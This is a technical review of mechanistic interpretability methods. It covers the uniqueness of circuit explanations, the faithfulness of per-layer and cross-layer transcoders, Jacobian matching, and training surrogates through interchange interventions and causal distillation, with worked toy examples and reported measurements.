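Mahale bases the argument for uniqueness on auditing. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and an audit is worth little if a second competent analyst would reach a contradictory conclusion. Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it, with 80% as the most lenient threshold. The most common claim about GPT-2 Small had 41% support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a scientific reason to want uniqueness, which is that anyone who believes a network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

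A pragmatist would reply that explanations only need to help people predict and control a system. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison justifies accepting several explanations only if they also predict the same results for the interventions people plan. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit {A} predicts every output correctly, but deleting A would not disable the behavior.

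Stricter criteria could reduce the number of candidates. Simplicity alone does not distinguish {A} from {B}, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation. They suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states and give causal grounds for anything it leaves out. Stability is another possible requirement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes stability guarantees and notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

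Better controls also help. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons seemed to matter for the answer, but replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing. Yavuz therefore found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

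If at least one candidate predicts every result exactly, adding more kinds of intervention can only reduce the number that pass. The right interventions to add are obvious in the network with two copies of X, but they are harder to identify in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs. When several explanations pass, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

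## Transcoders that match each layer but use other mechanisms

Researchers often trace a language model's circuits in a surrogate, in which transcoders replace the model's MLPs. They work out how the transcoders' parts affect each other. The resulting circuit describes the original model only if each transcoder is mechanistically faithful to the MLP it replaces.

### What a transcoder computes

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider network in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it for an MLP with input x as

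z = ReLU(Ex + b)

T(x) = Dz + c.

The encoder matrix E and the constants b determine z, the list of feature activations. Each column of the decoder matrix D is a vector that one feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over many inputs. The first term is the squared error in reconstructing the MLP's output. The second is the sum of the activations times a constant λ, which pushes most activations to zero. Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term the "faithfulness loss", but it measures behavioral agreement for a single layer.

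Earlier work on circuits used sparse autoencoders, which have nearly the same design as transcoders but reconstruct a vector of activations from itself. They provide readable features before and after an MLP, but no simple account of how the first set produces the second. A feature usually corresponds to a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that if a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one input, this does not show whether it would do so on other inputs, or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

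With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature i to feature j in a later layer is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where dᵢ is the first feature's decoder vector and eⱼ is the second's encoder vector. If the dot product is 0.5 and the activation is 4, the contribution is 2. Only the activation depends on the input. The dot product comes from the transcoders' weights, so it describes the connection on every input, and researchers can build a circuit by following the strongest connections backwards.

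Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders at combining sparsity with fidelity. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features interpretable. Neither result shows that the dot products describe connections in the original MLPs.

### From representation to computation

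Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks the field underestimated how large a change it was to move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a sparse autoencoder models a representation, so its features are a valid description of what a vector contains if they are readable and add up to that vector, even if they make the network's computation hard to follow. Because a transcoder models a computation, it can have readable features and accurate outputs but still use a different mechanism from the network's, which may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

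A transcoder's mechanism can differ from the network's only to a limited extent, because each transcoder has to predict the network's actual activations after a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step, and are therefore probably the same program.

The argument depends on how small the steps are. Suppose one program swaps neighboring numbers that are in the wrong order, and another finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next position. Given 2, 3, 1, the first program's first swap produces 2, 1, 3 and the second's produces 1, 3, 2, so a check after each swap distinguishes them. Given 3, 1, 2, both programs produce 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3, although they make different comparisons to choose the swaps.

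A transcoder can match an MLP layer's output without using the same mechanism, because thousands of neurons contribute to that output at once and their separate contributions can't be identified from the sum. Training also compares the two outputs only on the training inputs. Cross-layer transcoders are even less constrained, because their features can write to several layers and, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues, skip intermediate steps.

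### A transcoder that memorizes an input

Olah's example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. It uses two neurons per number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

In the training data, each xᵢ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns features that almost exactly match the layer's own neurons.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a new feature that responded to p as a whole and produced p as its output. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p. The new feature is unfaithful because the layer has no special response to p. It would be faithful if the layer had memorized p.

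A simplified version with only the first three numbers shows what the transcoder gains. The faithful features for positive inputs are ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃). Suppose that a memorizing transcoder instead has

- the feature ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which it adds to all three outputs;
- the feature ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), which it adds to the first output, and matching features for the second and third.

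| Input | Layer's output | Active features, faithful | Active features, memorizing | Output of memorizing transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0.2, 0.2, 0) |

Both transcoders are exact on p, but the memorizing one uses a single feature instead of three. In exchange, it makes errors on some other inputs. Training favors this tradeoff if p is common enough and the penalty on active features is strong enough.

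According to Olah, this kind of unfaithful feature requires training data that repeats an input and a loss that rewards sparsity. Memorizing p lowers the loss only because of the sparsity penalty, and that reduction would hardly affect the average loss if p were not repeated. When Olah varied the repetition and the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorization depended on their product.

Both conditions are probably common, since text contains many repeated passages and transcoders are sparse by design. But language models memorize some passages themselves, so a transcoder feature that responds to one passage may be faithful. Olah calls the note "very preliminary." The example shows that the problem can occur in a very simple layer, but not how often it occurs in language models.

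### Jacobian matching

The memorizing transcoder gives the right output on p but responds wrongly to small changes. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first of the layer's outputs should fall, but all three of the transcoder's outputs do. A function's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of these responses, with one entry for the rate at which each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are:

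```
Layer          Memorizing transcoder
1  0  0        1  1  1
0  1  0        1  1  1
0  0  1        1  1  1
```

Olah proposes *Jacobian matching*, which adds the sum of the squared differences between the entries to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_T‖².

Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating the penalty directly for a language model would take an enormous amount of computation. If a layer's inputs and outputs are vectors of 2,560 numbers, each Jacobian has about 6.5 million entries, and every input has a different Jacobian.

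Multiplying both matrices by a random vector v and comparing the results takes less computation. On average, the squared length of (J_MLP − J_T)v is proportional to the full penalty, and standard training software can calculate it without computing either matrix in full. In the example, let each entry of v be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The squared length is 12 when all three entries have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is 6, the same as the full penalty.

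A feature that responds to p as a whole makes each output depend on all three inputs, so it produces the wrong Jacobian even when its output is perfect. In Olah's experiment, penalizing errors in the Jacobian removed this memorizing feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated.

Olah also gives a more general reason to compare Jacobians. A ReLU layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, formed by multiplying the neuron's output weights by its input weights. Trivial symmetries do not change this sum, and it also reflects which neurons are active together.

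Jacobian matching still compares functions, however. The earlier three-neuron network and its reversed twin have the same Jacobian wherever it exists, even though opposite neurons are active. The method can help because it uses information about the function around each training input, and the function of a ReLU network with one hidden layer usually determines its neurons. Other fields also train surrogates on derivatives as well as outputs. *DeepLight* (2026) calls this Sobolev training and reports that it helped a surrogate for simulating light in tissue generalize better.

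A transcoder can also reduce the Jacobian penalty without becoming faithful. Olah observed that training can produce features that are barely active but have steep slopes, because they have large weights and very negative constants. In the simplified example, we can keep the memorizing feature and add a feature, ReLU(x₁ − 0.99), that is subtracted from the second and third outputs. We then add matching features for x₂ and x₃. At p, each new feature has an activation of 0.01, so the outputs fall only from 1 to 0.98, but the Jacobian now matches the layer's exactly.

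The activations in this altered transcoder add up to 1.03, versus 3 for the faithful features, so the penalty λ‖z‖₁ still favors memorization. A penalty on the number of active features would favor the faithful transcoder, which has three instead of four. Olah used a penalty based on the tanh function, which is closer to counting active features because it levels off as activations grow, and found that it helped significantly.

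Even a genuine exact match may be undesirable. Many researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which is called superposition. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones for other things the neurons help represent. A transcoder that reproduced the weak responses would model side effects of superposition. Olah therefore recommends a closer match but not a perfect one, though this advice rests on intuition about what the Jacobian looks like.

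### Measurements on language models

Researchers have since evaluated existing transcoders by comparing their Jacobians with those of the original layers. The usual score is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, including a score of about 0.3 for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open language model.

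Nearly all of this agreement came from features that copied a single neuron, meaning that their encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched that neuron's weights. These made up about 9% of the transcoder's features but 64% of its activations. On their own they also scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

Sparse transcoders cannot reach a score of 1, so 0.3 is not as bad as it looks. Near any input, a transcoder can respond in no more independent directions than it has active features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) notes that an MLP responds in many more. The Gemma transcoder has about 47 active features at a time. If the MLP responded equally strongly in 2,560 directions, the highest possible score would be √(47/2,560), or about 0.14. Real MLPs respond more strongly in some directions than in others, so the actual limit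 is higher.

To account for the transcoder's sparsity, Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the MLP with only its most active neurons left on, keeping as many neurons as the transcoder had active features. In the later layers of the Gemma models, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders, so sparsity explains only part of the mismatch.

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary Anthropic update by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, avoids the limit with surrogates whose active units each apply a linear map to the input instead of adding a fixed vector. A few units can therefore respond in many directions. On an 18-layer language model, these surrogates had substantially higher Jacobian scores than transcoders with the same number of active units. Larger transcoders appeared to score worse, so adding features may not solve the problem.

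Features that do not copy neurons may also vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had about 260,000 features, but only about 20,000 in one had a close match in the other, and over half of those copied neurons. With a different training method, about 67,000 features recurred, most of which did not copy neurons, so instability varies between transcoders.

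Many of the other features are easy to interpret. For 76% of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", researchers found a transcoder feature whose most strongly activating example contained the pair, compared with 0% for individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such pairs as separate units. A feature that is easy to interpret may describe a pattern in the text that the MLP handles in some other way.

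One experiment tested the features' effect on behavior. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that copied these neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing the less closely matched features had no strong effect. But the Jacobian scores cover only very small changes to a layer's input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not systematically compare larger interventions.

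Their results also suggest that matching each layer more closely does not necessarily make the whole model match more closely. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction to the output. This reconstructed individual layers less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original's. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on those predictions, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct layers.

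No one knows the right features for Gemma or Llama. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Most of the neurons they examined had a clear meaning. They then trained a transcoder on one of the MLPs, with as many features as the MLP had neurons and the same sparsity, so it could in principle have copied the MLP exactly.

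The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was only 0.01. But when Korznikov and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the closest decoder vector, the average cosine similarity was 0.709 (an angle of about 45°). A sparse autoencoder did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. Training on the layer's computation therefore recovered the neurons better than training on its output alone, but many neurons were still poorly matched even though the transcoder reproduced the output almost perfectly. The average counts rarely and frequently active neurons equally, so some of the poorly matched neurons may have little effect on the error.

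Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that transcoders have a different mathematical form from the layers they replace, which makes it hard to relate a transcoder's description of a layer to the network's weights.

There appears to be no published test of whether Jacobian matching makes language-model transcoders more faithful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 survey, still describes it as a proposed solution. The extra computation may not be the main obstacle. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper, added a Jacobian term to the training of paired sparse autoencoders on language models. A post announcing the paper reports that this took only about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder. However, that term makes the Jacobian sparse instead of matching it to the original layer's, so the experiment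 does not show that matching would work.

### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah separates two complaints about transcoders. They may not capture the network's true mechanism, or they may capture it in an unnecessarily complicated way, for example by using many separate features to approximate a quantity that varies smoothly. Olah considers unfaithfulness the more serious problem, because researchers can still learn true things about the network from a faithful but complicated transcoder, though with more effort.

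The two goals can conflict. In the absolute-value example, the memorizing feature explains p more simply, with one active feature instead of three, but the explanation is false. A stronger sparsity penalty would make such features more likely.

It can also be hard to tell whether a transcoder is unfaithful or merely inefficient. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders represented addition with features for individual sums, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. The transcoder is faithful but inefficient if its features only divide that transformation into small pieces, and unfaithful if they replace it with a table of stored answers. Either version could give the right answer to every sum in the training data. Researchers could look for a difference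 by moving the network's internal representation of one number partway towards that of another and comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond.

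## Cross-layer transcoders that skip intermediate steps

A transcoder that replaces a single MLP can misrepresent that MLP, as Olah's memorizing feature does, but it keeps the layers in order, with each working on what the earlier ones produced. A cross-layer transcoder's features can write to their own layer and every later one, so they can produce a late layer's output early and skip the steps in between.

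### One feature built up over many layers

Anthropic adopted this design to make circuits shorter. In many language models, the residual stream vector grows from layer to layer, so early information fades in comparison unless later MLPs amplify it. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification with a separate feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should complete with "Denmark". Per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in layer 1, and the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

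When several layers build up the same feature in this way, they act like one large MLP, and researchers speak of cross-layer superposition. To capture it, a cross-layer transcoder computes feature activations from the MLP input x at each layer ℓ,

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

and predicts the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ.

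JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

### From replacement model to attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Swapping all of a model's MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers kept only those where the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

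To match the original model more closely, researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. It adds the transcoder's errors on that prompt as constants and reuses the attention patterns and normalization values from the original model's run. Its outputs match the original's exactly. This agreement is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism, because the corrections would produce it for any transcoder, however poor.

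An attribution graph describes the local replacement model's computation on the prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's direct contribution to the second. It is computed as with per-layer transcoders, but summed over all the layers the first feature writes to before the second feature's layer. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, typically removing about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behavior explained by about 20%.

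In Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=", one path uses a lookup feature for 6 and 9 to work out the last digit, and others estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95.

The graphs do not explain attention, because they take the attention patterns as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter in the prompt but did not show how the model identified option B as correct.

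### How well the graphs predict interventions

To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graph's predictions. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in the addition example, Haiku output 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model output 91.

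Such experiments are weaker tests than they appear. The researchers usually changed several features at once, often pushed them to negative values to get a clear effect, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also held attention fixed, which almost guarantees that one feature will directly affect another as the graph predicts. The informative evidence is whether the effect then spreads to further features and to the output.

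Two broader tests give numbers:

- On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.
- They made the same small changes in the original and the local replacement model, then compared how the internal vectors shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, an angle of roughly 37°, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

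The graphs therefore predict the effects of an intervention reasonably well just after it, but poorly many layers later. Larger transcoders reconstructed the layers more accurately but matched the original model slightly less closely under perturbation. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so these tests do not show that the results are specific to the cross-layer design.

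Ameisen and colleagues recognized a risk specific to cross-layer transcoders. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful if the original model works the way the per-layer graph shows.

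### A two-step network rewritten in one step

Nobody knows the true mechanism for the Copenhagen prompt. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* avoids this difficulty with a hand-built network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

The inputs are 1 or −1, and the answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer, layer 0, has four neurons:

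- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Either e or f is 1 if the first pair differs, and either g or h is 1 if the second pair differs. Layer 1 has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), for example, e and g are 1, so i is 1.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure it used eight features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs with a true answer and push the final output up. The other four respond when one of the pairs is equal and push the output down. The transcoder works like a lookup table that maps the inputs directly to the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed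 it perfectly, but their layer-1 features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

We can write a similar shortcut by hand:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b − c + d − 3).

Each term detects one of the four true cases. For example, on (1, −1, 1, −1), the first term is 1 and the others are 0. The formula gives the right value of i on all 16 inputs and on every other real input between −1 and 1, so testing new inputs in that range would not reveal that it skips the intermediate steps.

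Intervening on e distinguishes the network from the formula. If we set e to 0 while the network runs on (1, −1, 1, −1), only g is left and i falls to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The formula doesn't use e, so its output stays at 1.

A lookup table can easily cover a network with only 16 possible inputs, and the researchers caution that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger models. If the task had ten pairs instead of two, the two-step method would need 21 neurons and the one-step formula would need 1,024 terms. But at most one of those terms would be active on any of the task's inputs, and a sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, regardless of the dictionary's size. Cross-layer transcoders with millions of features could contain many small lookup tables.

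### Why extra decoders cost little

The transcoder already has to activate some features in layer 0 to reconstruct that layer's output. Making those features write to layer 1 as well increases the sparsity penalty much less than activating new ones there.

In *Circuit Tracing*, each feature adds a penalty proportional to

tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a),

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and d is a single long vector made by joining all the feature's decoder vectors end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, d has length √N, not N. The table compares two ways of adding a vector of length 1 to a later layer's output when c and a are both 1.

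| Way of writing to the later layer | Penalty before | Penalty after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra decoder on an active feature | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| New feature in the later layer | 0.76 | 1.52 | 0.76 |

Some transcoders instead use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and does not penalize extra decoders.

No weighted sum of e, f, g and h equals i on all 16 inputs, so a transcoder that copied these four neurons would need a second step to produce i. To skip that step, it has to learn different features in layer 0, and the trained transcoder used more features there than the per-layer version did. Training still favors the shortcut whenever it saves more features in later layers than it adds in layer 0, because the loss has no term for preserving intermediate steps.

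The usual scores for attribution graphs would not reveal the problem either. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through features rather than from the transcoder's errors. The XOR transcoder makes no errors, so its score would be perfect. Errors can also enter at fewer points along shorter paths, which could raise the score of a transcoder that skips steps. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37. In a joint 2025 report from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher on GPT-2 than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters. Cross-layer graphs therefore leave less unexplained, but their explanations could still be wrong.

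### Early layers in larger models

If the penalty encourages shortcuts in language models too, cross-layer transcoders should concentrate their activity in early layers. The paper with the XOR example also reports results for both kinds of transcoder trained on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active at a time. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, also trained jointly, the number was similar across layers.

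They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on memorized passages, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. Every layer contributed about equally to the model's top prediction with per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1 with a cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is less controlled, because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders. The design is also meant to produce some concentration, since a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 should appear only once, in layer 0.

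The pattern in GPT-2 does not hold in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on it in *Cross-Layer TopK*. Their method activates 360 features per token and learns how to divide them among the layers. Activity peaked in the middle, at 14.4 features in layer 16, where the MLPs were hardest to reconstruct. A transcoder with the older JumpReLU design also had its peak activity in that layer.

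Yet layer 3 had 13.8 active features, far more than expected from its low reconstruction error, and the last layer had only 0.9, which fits the idea that early features perform some of the later layers' computation. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as the XOR paper, that early features can write to all later layers with little extra sparsity penalty. These counts don't show that the transcoder skips a step the model performs, because genuine cross-layer superposition could produce the same distribution.

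A task with a known mechanism offers more direct evidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder to GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt, whichever year that is. Many of the transcoder's features resembled these neurons, but one contributed to the answer only when the year in the prompt ended in 11, which looks more like a stored special case than a comparison. Another promoted large numbers almost regardless of the year. Goodfire chose the features using only the 1711 prompt, so narrow features for 11 may be overrepresented. The result concerns how the transcoder divides up a comparison, not whether it skips layers.

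### Two accounts of the MIT license

The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a behavior. The MIT license, which accompanies much open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorized the license and predicts "sell" with near certainty. The paper with the XOR example also traces this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

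The per-layer graph combines general knowledge of language with a little memorization. One group of late features promotes any form of the word "sell". Another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together, the two groups favor "sell" over both "selling" and "edit".

The cross-layer graph also has features for saying "sell", but they connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify individual tokens or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features. If the graph is right, the model just recognizes the passage and retrieves the next word.

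The researchers tested the present-tense features in other contexts. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing the features at moderate strength made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. The features therefore correspond to something that can control Gemma's choice of verb form in several contexts, which is evidence against treating them as part of a memorized license.

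This does not settle how Gemma normally arrives at "sell", which remains unknown. As the dispute over dormant pathways showed, a direction can change the output when researchers push on it even if the model does not normally rely on it. Per-layer transcoders are not a reliable standard either, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that their local behavior often differs from the MLP's. Gemma may retrieve the license from a shallow table, in which case the cross-layer account is right and the intermediate steps are artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

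### Checks and remedies

A quick first check is to compare how many features are active in each layer of the two kinds of transcoder. A large difference, or a layer with active neurons but no active features, is a reason to look more closely.

Suppose a cross-layer transcoder represents two layers with one feature. The most direct check is to hide the first layer's output from the second in the original model. If the layers only reinforce the same information, the behavior should largely survive. If the second layer transforms an intermediate result, the behavior should fail. In the XOR network, hiding e, f, g and h from layer 1 leaves i at 0 on every input, so the transcoder's single step cannot be the network's mechanism. The check is harder in a language model, where researchers must first find the direction that carries the intermediate result.

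The XOR paper's researchers also proposed several changes to training:

- *Penalize uneven activity across layers.* This might force a transcoder to invent features for layers that do very little.
- *Penalize each decoder vector separately.* Writing to N layers would then count as N, not √N. The researchers considered this the most promising change to try first.
- *Limit how far a feature can write*, for example to the next five layers. In an 80-layer model, this would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. But a feature could still skip steps within its range, and the XOR shortcut has to reach only one layer ahead.
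- *Reward features that track real neurons* in their own layer, in addition to reconstructing outputs.

They had not systematically tested any of these when they proposed them, and the abstract of the ICML 2026 version mentions no such tests. One practitioner who tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 reported informally that activity was about as uneven across layers as before. The tanh in the penalty may be part of the reason. In the earlier example, an extra decoder adds 0.20 to the total penalty with separate penalties, up from 0.13, but this is still far below the 0.76 that a new feature adds, because tanh levels off.

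Zhuo and colleagues' experiments suggest that cross-layer transcoders perform slightly worse when their activity is spread evenly across layers. A transcoder that had to use exactly ten features in every layer left 27.6% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained and had a replacement score of 0.58. A version with the same total but no fixed number per layer left 27.1% unexplained and scored 0.62. Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether either version was more faithful. Ten active features in a late layer could still represent minor details while the answer came from an early feature.

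## Training a surrogate to share the network's mechanism

A cross-layer transcoder learns to match the output of every MLP, but its training loss does not depend on how it produces those outputs, so it can skip steps that the network performs. Jacobian matching would add some information about how each layer responds to small changes. Other methods include more of the mechanism in training by making the surrogate match the network's weights, its activations at every layer, or its outputs after internal states are swapped.

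### Training on swapped states

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the interchange intervention from a test into a training method. Researchers choose an algorithm and decide in advance which neurons should hold each of its variables. They then train the network to give the algorithm's output after every swap. The loss is

Σ Loss(A(b, s), N(b, s)),

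where the sum runs over pairs of base b and source s. A(b, s) is the algorithm's output on b after one of its variables takes its value from s, and N(b, s) is the network's output after the matching swap. Pairs in which b and s are the same input contribute an ordinary training loss. A loss of zero on every pair guarantees that the algorithm, with that variable as its only inner step, is a causal abstraction of the network.

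Their smallest example is a network that should answer "true" only when two bits, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It has two neurons,

- h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both bits are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. The algorithm simply stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another. If we take the first variable from the source (1, 0) and put it into the base (0, 1), the algorithm holds two ones and returns "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an IIA of 81.25%. One training step on this swap raises the two large weights by about 0.05 and slightly adjusts the output step. All 32 swaps then succeed, and the network's ordinary answers stay the same.

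A larger experiment used images of four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The test images had some digits in positions where they never appeared during training.

| Training method | Correct answers on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by exchanging digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
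| Interchange intervention | 93.9% | 94.9% |

Exchanging digits in the images worked almost as well as exchanging internal states, probably because each variable depends on only one part of the image. Without swaps between different positions in the grid, the network got only 0.1% of the test images right.

In another experiment, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Training it on extra sentences, made by exchanging phrases, produced perfect answers but a very low IIA. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the researchers placed the variable in the sixth layer or later. The low IIA does not prove that the network trained on extra sentences lacked the variable, since that network was not trained to store it in the chosen place. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied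 to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to predict blood sugar in people with diabetes, likewise notes that different mappings can give different results.

### Swaps in distillation

In these experiments, the network changes to fit an algorithm that people wrote. A surrogate has to change to fit an existing network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, did this with a 12-layer BERT as the teacher and students of three or six layers. Their loss is

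L = L_task + L_output + L_state + L_swap.

The first three terms, which come from ordinary distillation, reward the student for filling in missing words, for giving the same probabilities as the teacher, and for having last-layer vectors similar to the teacher's. The fourth term compares the two models' probabilities after matching swaps of their internal vectors. Each training step swaps the vectors at 30% of the token positions in one layer of the student and makes the corresponding swap in the teacher.

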